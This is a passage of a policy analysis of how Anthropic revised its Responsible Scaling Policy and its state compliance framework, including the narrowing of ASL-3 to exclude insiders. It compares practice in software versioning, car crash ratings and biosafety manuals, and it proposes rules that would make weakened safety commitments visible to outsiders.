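| 1.1 | 2 March 2026 | New risk tiers in all four categories; first tiers for harmful manipulation | 3.0, six days earlier |
| 1.2 | 8 June 2026 | New wording for the automated-research tier and the novel-weapons threshold | 3.1, 67 days earlier, and 3.3, 13 days earlier |
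| 2 | 24 July 2026 | New wording for the automated-research tier | 3.4, 16 days earlier |

The automated-research tier kept its label, Tier 2, through both the June and July revisions. The compliance document therefore also contains redefinitions under an unchanged name, and these have legal implications.

Anthropic commits in the document to publish a changelog with justifications within thirty days of any material update, which is more than California requires. But Zhu found that Anthropic has withdrawn the three earlier versions, so outsiders can't check the changelog unless they saved their own copies. One early reader complained that the site made the document hard to download or copy from.

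The missing texts matter more for some revisions than for others. In the July entry, Anthropic says it was matching version 3.4 of the RSP, which is public and has a redline, so readers can make a good guess at what changed. The June entry is similar. The March entry, which covers every category of risk, gives much less information about what changed.

When it introduced the framework, Anthropic praised California's law for ensuring that "these commitments can't be abandoned quietly later". In context, those commitments were transparency practices such as publishing a framework and reporting on new models. The law protects those practices, because a large developer that stopped publishing a framework would violate it. It protects the framework's contents much less. A developer can replace a threshold, publish the new text with a sentence of justification and take down the old version, apparently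 without breaking any of the three state laws.

Withdrawing old versions also makes it harder to check whether a company kept its commitments. Anyone checking whether Anthropic complied with its framework on 15 April 2026 needs version 1.1, which was in force that day. A regulator could ask Anthropic for that version, but journalists, customers and the public would have to judge the company's conduct in April by rules it wrote in July.

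## How version rules could make a redefinition visible

The state laws don't require version numbers or changelogs, so the most specific rules on revising a level like ASL-3 are the ones Anthropic wrote for itself.

### Anthropic's rule for changing its policy

| | Version 1.0 (2023) | Version 2.2 (2025) | Version 3.4 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who proposes a change | Not specified | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | The same |
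| Who approves it | The board, after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust | The board, in consultation with the Trust | The same |
| When the public must have the new text | "before they are implemented" | "before any changes take effect" | "prior to or on its effective date" |
| What Anthropic must record | Updates, noted in the document | "any differences from the prior draft" | "the differences from the prior draft" |

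Under this rule the Trust can object to a change but can't block it. Under version 2.2, the two people who proposed amendments also decided whether Anthropic had met a standard. They could propose an easier standard and then rule that the company had met it, with only the board's approval needed in between.

Changing "before" to "prior to or on" technically weakens the rule, because a company that publishes a new text on the day it takes effect could fail the old rule but passes the new one. The change makes little practical difference, because neither wording gives outsiders time to react before a new text applies. The old rule set no minimum notice, so Anthropic could have published a change at 11 p.m. and applied it at midnight. On Anthropic's page of policy updates, each version's entry has the same date as the version itself, so the new wording probably just describes what the company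 was already doing.

Read literally, the duty to record "any differences" covers all of them, so Anthropic already had, on paper, a requirement for something close to the complete list that critics want. Its practice has been less strict. The changelog entry for version 2.2 left out the loss of the ASL-4 milestone, which readers could find only in the redline. The entry for version 3.0, as Anthropic reprints it in version 3.4, is two sentences long, and one of them refers readers to a blog post.

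Anthropic keeps old versions of the policy available but has not promised to do so. The only version that 3.4 commits it to keeping on its website is the current one. In the same document, Anthropic does promise to keep past editions of the Frontier Safety Roadmap, a set of goals it describes as "not hard commitments".

Version 1.0 had one amendment rule that meaningfully constrained Anthropic. If a model triggered a test and Anthropic decided that the test had been too cautious, the company had to write new tests and update the published policy before it could resume training. Anthropic dropped that rule when it stopped relying on tests fixed in advance.

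### Lowering safeguards because of a rival

In version 2.2, a footnote to the amendment rule allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a rival passed a capability threshold without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and invest significantly in making the case for regulation to the US government.

Anthropic did not cite this reason when it narrowed ASL-3 in May 2025. It used the ordinary procedure, which required no such acknowledgement. The policy therefore required more of Anthropic if it lowered its safeguards because of a competitor than if it changed its mind about a threat.

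The footnote also didn't specify whether outsiders would see a change in the label. Anthropic could have decided that models past a certain threshold now needed only ASL-2, which would show in the label, or it could have changed what ASL-3 requires and kept the label.

Version 3.4 has no such clause, since Anthropic no longer promises to meet the strictest safeguards whatever its rivals do. An appendix now describes when competitors' behaviour obliges Anthropic to do more. In two situations, Anthropic must delay. In a third, where a rival has introduced a significantly better protection that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost, Anthropic must make a significant effort to match it but does not necessarily have to delay anything.

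### How software, car ratings and biosafety handle revisions

Programmers face a similar problem when one program relies on another. Many follow a convention called semantic versioning, in which a version number has three parts, as in 2.1.0. The developer raises the first number after a change that could break programs relying on the old behaviour, the second after adding features that leave the old ones working, and the third after fixing a bug. Someone whose program works with 2.1.0 can install 2.2.0 without much thought but has to check before moving to 3.0.0. The convention also forbids changing a version after release, so even a small correction needs a new number. Meta broke this rule when it published two different texts as version 1.1 of its framework.

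Just as a software update can break programs that depend on it, weakening a safety level, unlike strengthening it, can make people's beliefs about what it protects against false. So a framework that followed the software convention would raise the first version number for any weakening, even if the same change made the level stricter in another respect. Under that rule, Anthropic's version 2.2 should have been version 3.0.

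Euro NCAP, which crash-tests cars for the European market, gave the Fiat Punto five stars in 2005 and none in 2017. The tests had changed much more than the car had. Each safety rating carries the year of the test, so a buyer can see that five stars in 2005 and five stars in 2017 were earned under different requirements.

Dates work well for cars because the tests have generally become harder, and carmakers don't set them. A buyer who assumes a newer rating is more demanding will usually be right. The same assumption about ASL-3 would have been wrong in May 2025, so a date alone could have made the new standard look better than the old one. A year would not have distinguished the two. Anthropic's changelog names version 2.1 "RSP-2025", and "ASL-3 (2025)" would have been an accurate label both before and after the change.

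The four biosafety levels in the US biosafety manual, on which Anthropic loosely modeled its own levels, have kept their names for decades while the text behind them has changed. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the National Institutes of Health published the manual's first edition in 1984 and its sixth in 2020. A safety officer who needs to be exact can cite the edition. Anthropic has revised its policy more often, publishing nine versions in under three years.

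Editions show which text applies, but readers still have to find out what changed. The manual's other advantage is that laboratories don't write the requirements for Biosafety Level 3, so a laboratory can't change them just before it opens. Anthropic borrowed the numbering, but it writes the standard it has to meet.

Keeping every version available is useful even without a good numbering scheme. Zinner compared three versions of one passage in Anthropic's filings for its stock market listing, dated 26 October, 2 November and 10 November 2026. The first warned that Anthropic might not notice a significant acceleration of its research until afterwards. The second added that this had already happened. The third dropped a sentence saying that Anthropic had not designated any current model as exceeding its automated-research threshold. Zinner found no separate announcement of the new determination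 in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page, but could reconstruct the change because all three filings were public.

### Five rules applied to May 2025

The table applies five possible rules to the insider change and the release of Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025. The fourth rule uses an assumed period of 90 days.

| Rule | What readers would have learned | What Anthropic would have had to do | What the rule would have missed |
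|---|---|---|---|
| Put the version in the label: "ASL-3 (RSP 2.2)" | Which text defined the level | Add a few characters | That the text was new, and weaker than the last one |
| List every changed commitment with its direction | That three commitments on insiders had become weaker | Write three entries | How many people the exclusion covered |
| Report whether the model also meets the previous version | Whether Anthropic's security would have passed version 2.1 | Assess itself against "most insider risk" | Whether the old standard was worth keeping |
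| Bar loosening for 90 days before first applying a level | That the level had not become easier since February | Meet the old footnote, use equivalent interim measures, or wait | Anything loosened before the period or after the release |
| Have an outsider classify the change | Whether an independent expert agreed that it was minor | Share its access figures in confidence and wait for an answer | Anything Anthropic did not show the expert |

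**Putting the policy version in the label** takes almost no effort, but it would have done little to reveal the change when Claude Opus 4 was released. That was the first model Anthropic released under ASL-3, so there was no earlier model labeled "ASL-3 (RSP 2.1)" to compare it with. A reader would have had to wonder whether version 2.1 was different and then check.

A label with a version number would be more useful now, because Anthropic promises in version 3.4 of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) to maintain its "ASL-3 protections" without listing the attackers they should keep out. If it had written "ASL-3 (RSP 2.2)", readers could reasonably expect version 2.2's list of attackers to apply, including its exclusion of insiders.

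If a model stays on sale after the policy changes, its label should cite the version against which the developer last checked the model's protections. Version 2.2 required Anthropic to re-approve its ASL-3 safeguards at least once a year, which would have been a natural time to update the label. The policy's version number can also change when the level has not. Version 3.2 mainly gave the Trust more power over outside reviews, so a new label after that revision would have wrongly suggested that the level had changed.

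Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* is a better model, though it is less prominent. It archives former goals, each with the date on which the company set that wording. For example, it preserves a goal on finding jailbreaks "as set on: February 19, 2026", with the dates of its completion and its removal from the current list. If the parts of ASL-3 had separate dates, the insider exclusion would have been dated 14 May 2025, and the rest of the security standard would have kept an earlier date. Readers of the activation report would have seen that the exclusion was eight days old.

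Zhu proposes that the law require developers to list each material change to a commitment, and whether it strengthens or weakens that commitment, in a form that readers can check against the text. For the insider change, the list would have repeated the wider exclusion, which Anthropic's changelog disclosed clearly, and added the weaker promise and the lost milestone.

Zhu thinks a redline would automatically satisfy the duty, but it wouldn't if the direction of a change has to be explicit, because a redline doesn't state it. Zhu also recognises that a developer could comply only in form by marking every edit without flagging the ones that matter.

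The list's location matters as much as its contents. People who read the launch announcement on 22 May had no reason to open a changelog from the previous week. Anthropic has since improved on this by including a section in its August 2026 Risk Report on changes to the policy since the previous report, with separate entries for the automated-research threshold, the novel-weapons threshold, coverage dates, redactions and governance. A similar section in the ASL-3 activation report would have shown the change to the readers it was most likely to mislead.

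A rule requiring companies to report their result under the previous version as well would have been the most informative one in May 2025. One sentence saying whether Anthropic's protections also met version 2.1 would have answered much of the suspicion about the timing.

That sentence would have been hard to write because Anthropic never defined "most insider risk". It would have had to choose a reading, state it and test its controls against it. It might instead have said that it had not checked, which would still have been useful because readers could have distinguished controls that had not been assessed from controls that had passed.

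If a developer has to report only whether a model also meets the previous version of its safety policy, it could get round the rule by revising twice. For example, it could weaken a level in version 2.2, correct a spelling mistake in version 2.3 a day later, and then truthfully report that a model released under version 2.3 also meets version 2.2. The report should therefore cover every version in force over some period, such as the past year.

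The rule could also apply to triggers. Anthropic revised its automated-research threshold a week before the date its August 2026 Risk Report applies to. Giving the result under both the old and new wordings would show whether the revision changed it.

A bar on loosening requirements in the 90 days before 22 May 2025 would have started on 21 February. It would have covered both version 2.1, which Anthropic published on 31 March, and version 2.2, published on 14 May. It would also have caught the dropped promise to define ASL-4 evaluations. A 30-day bar would have caught only the insider change in version 2.2.

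Anthropic could still have published the narrower footnote on 14 May, but could not have relied on it for a first ASL-3 release until 12 August. To release Claude Opus 4 on 22 May, Anthropic would have had to meet the old footnote or provide equivalent protection by other means. If it already met the old footnote, this restriction would not have affected the release.

This rule is the strongest of the five, and the easiest for developers to resent, because it would have changed Anthropic's conduct and not just its disclosure. But a bar that begins 90 days before activation gives developers a reason to delay precautionary activations like Anthropic's. The bar could instead apply only when a developer can no longer rule out needing the stricter level, which would exempt voluntary activation. Its start would then depend on an internal decision that outsiders can't date, as they still can't for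 Claude Opus 4.

**An outside classification** is the only one of these rules that could have given readers a reliable idea of the size of the change. An outside expert who had seen how many staff had access could have reported that the excluded group was small, or that it posed most of the insider risk, without publishing the number.

Anthropic could extend its outside review of Risk Reports to amendments, which it doesn't currently cover. Under version 3.4, outside reviewers get a Risk Report within a week of the board and the Trust receiving it, and Anthropic asks them to comment within 30 days. Anthropic could show them the old text, the new text and the proposed description of a change in the same way.

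A 30-day review that began on 14 May would have ended on 13 June, three weeks after the release. To keep its launch date, Anthropic would have needed to submit the change by 22 April. That was about three weeks after it published version 2.1 with the old footnote, so it may not yet have decided on the change.

The supply of suitable reviewers is limited. Anthropic calls its outside reviews an experiment because there are "no well-established organizations or procedures for this sort of practice". A reviewer that handled every small edit from a dozen developers would have less time to test models.

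### Who decides what counts as minor

Anthropic's version numbers look a little like semantic versioning, in that the first number changes for rewrites and the second for smaller revisions. The table shows what the numbers would be if every weakening required a new first number.

| Anthropic's number | Anthropic's description | Example of a weakening | New number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | "more flexible and nuanced" | State programmes targeting Anthropic no longer covered | 2.0 |
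| 2.1 | "minor updates" | Promise to define ASL-4 evaluations dropped | 3.0 |
| 2.2 | "a minor revision" | Insiders with access excluded | 4.0 |
| 3.0 | "a comprehensive rewrite" | Unilateral promise to pause dropped | 5.0 |
| 3.1 | "two minor updates" | Four weakenings, by Zhu's count | 6.0 |
| 3.2 | No size given | None in the changelog | 6.1 |
| 3.3 | No size given | Unclear from the changelog, which gives no direction for the new weapons threshold | 6.2 or 7.0 |
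| 3.4 | "five changes" | Fewer staff see the unredacted Risk Report | 7.0 or 8.0 |

All three revisions that Anthropic called minor contained a weakening. This doesn't mean that Anthropic was being dishonest, since "minor" ordinarily means small and a company can sincerely think that a weakening is small. Semantic versioning classifies changes by compatibility rather than size, so even a one-line edit requires a new first number if it breaks other people's programs.

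A developer that decides alone how to number a change has a reason to call it minor, since a new first number invites questions. Software developers have the same incentive and also misjudge changes by accident, but their mislabeled changes break other people's programs, often within hours, and users soon complain. When a company mislabels a weaker safety level, nothing stops working, and the first sign that the label was wrong could be a theft.

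Outsiders therefore need a way to challenge a revision's version number, and they can use the test for weakening. If they can describe one arrangement that fails the old text but passes the new one, the revision needs a new first number. For the insider change, one such arrangement is a company that protects its weights well against everyone except its own engineers, who could copy them unnoticed. The developer could then be required to correct the number or explain why the example is wrong. Outsiders can make this challenge without inside information or a judgment about the company's motives.

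The test treats small and large changes alike, though. Changing "before" to "prior to or on" would require a new first number, even though almost nobody should care about that change. As the last column of the table shows, six or seven of Anthropic's eight revisions would have counted as major, and people soon stop noticing a warning that appears every few months. A numbering scheme can reliably signal that something became weaker, but to find out whether it matters, readers need the list of changes and, where the facts are confidential, someone independent who has seen them.

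### What the rules would cost

Some requirements should be loosened, and rules that delay this would prolong mistakes. If Anthropic had been required to wait 90 days before lengthening its three-month testing interval, its staff would have had to rush through roughly one more round of evaluations. That burden is usually tolerable, but not in an emergency, so a waiting period would need an emergency exception. The emergency clause in version 1.0 is a reasonable model, because it required Anthropic to consult government authorities and make its case public as far as possible.

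A developer that discovers a bad rule just before a release can also break the rule openly, as Anthropic in effect did with its late evaluations in 2024. Readers could then see both the standard and the departure from it. This option is much less attractive when a state can enforce the framework that contains the rule, because the developer can now be fined for an open breach but not for an amendment.

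The more serious drawback is that developers might write vaguer policies. If every changed commitment has to appear on a public list, the easiest way to keep the list short is to commit to less. This takes little rewording. A lawyer who knew Zhu's coding rules would introduce a list of items with "for example" rather than "including" from the start. Zhu treats a list that begins with "including" as defining what a commitment covers, so removing an item is a material change, whereas a list that begins with "for example" is only an illustration, and a developer can shorten it without making a material change.

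Version rules also fail when the wording is vague, because the developer can change what it does without editing the text. In Version 3.4, Anthropic promises "a number of noteworthy security controls" as part of the ASL-3 protections. It could replace half of those controls without changing the sentence, and no label or redline would show it, so rules about text need rules about practice alongside them. Anthropic has made a start on these, since it has to report noteworthy departures from the practices in its Risk Reports. It also promises to try hard to ensure that lasting changes don't significantly increase risk.

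This problem limits what version rules can achieve, but it isn't a good reason to do without them. Developers were already making their wording less specific when they had no duty to list their changes. Replacing a specific promise with a vague one would also appear on the list as a weakening, at least the first time.

Long labels are a smaller problem. Few people will say "ASL-3 Security Standard (RSP 2.2)" in conversation, and journalists will shorten it. The full form is needed only where somebody may later rely on the exact meaning, such as in a launch announcement, a report on a model's safeguards or a contract. A distributor could insist on a dated version so that a later edit would not change what it had agreed to. Researchers need to name the version too, and Zhu recommends that anyone who scores a framework do so and score it again after a revision.

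Most of these rules seem unlikely to help thieves, though developers may also object that some of the disclosures would. An attacker would learn nothing about how a company protects its weights from a version label, a list of edits to a public document or a waiting period. The result under the previous version is more sensitive, because an attacker would learn from a "no" that Anthropic had not dealt with most insider risk. But anyone who read the new footnote on 14 May already knew that Anthropic had stopped promising to protect the weights from staff with access. In February 2026 Anthropic went further and wrote that it had not yet made the investments needed to stop sophisticated insiders.

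If publishing a plain answer would be dangerous, the developer could share it privately. For example, the notice that Anthropic had to give the US government about a model beyond ASL-2 could have stated which version defined the stronger level, when Anthropic had last loosened that definition, and whether the model's safeguards would have met the earlier one.
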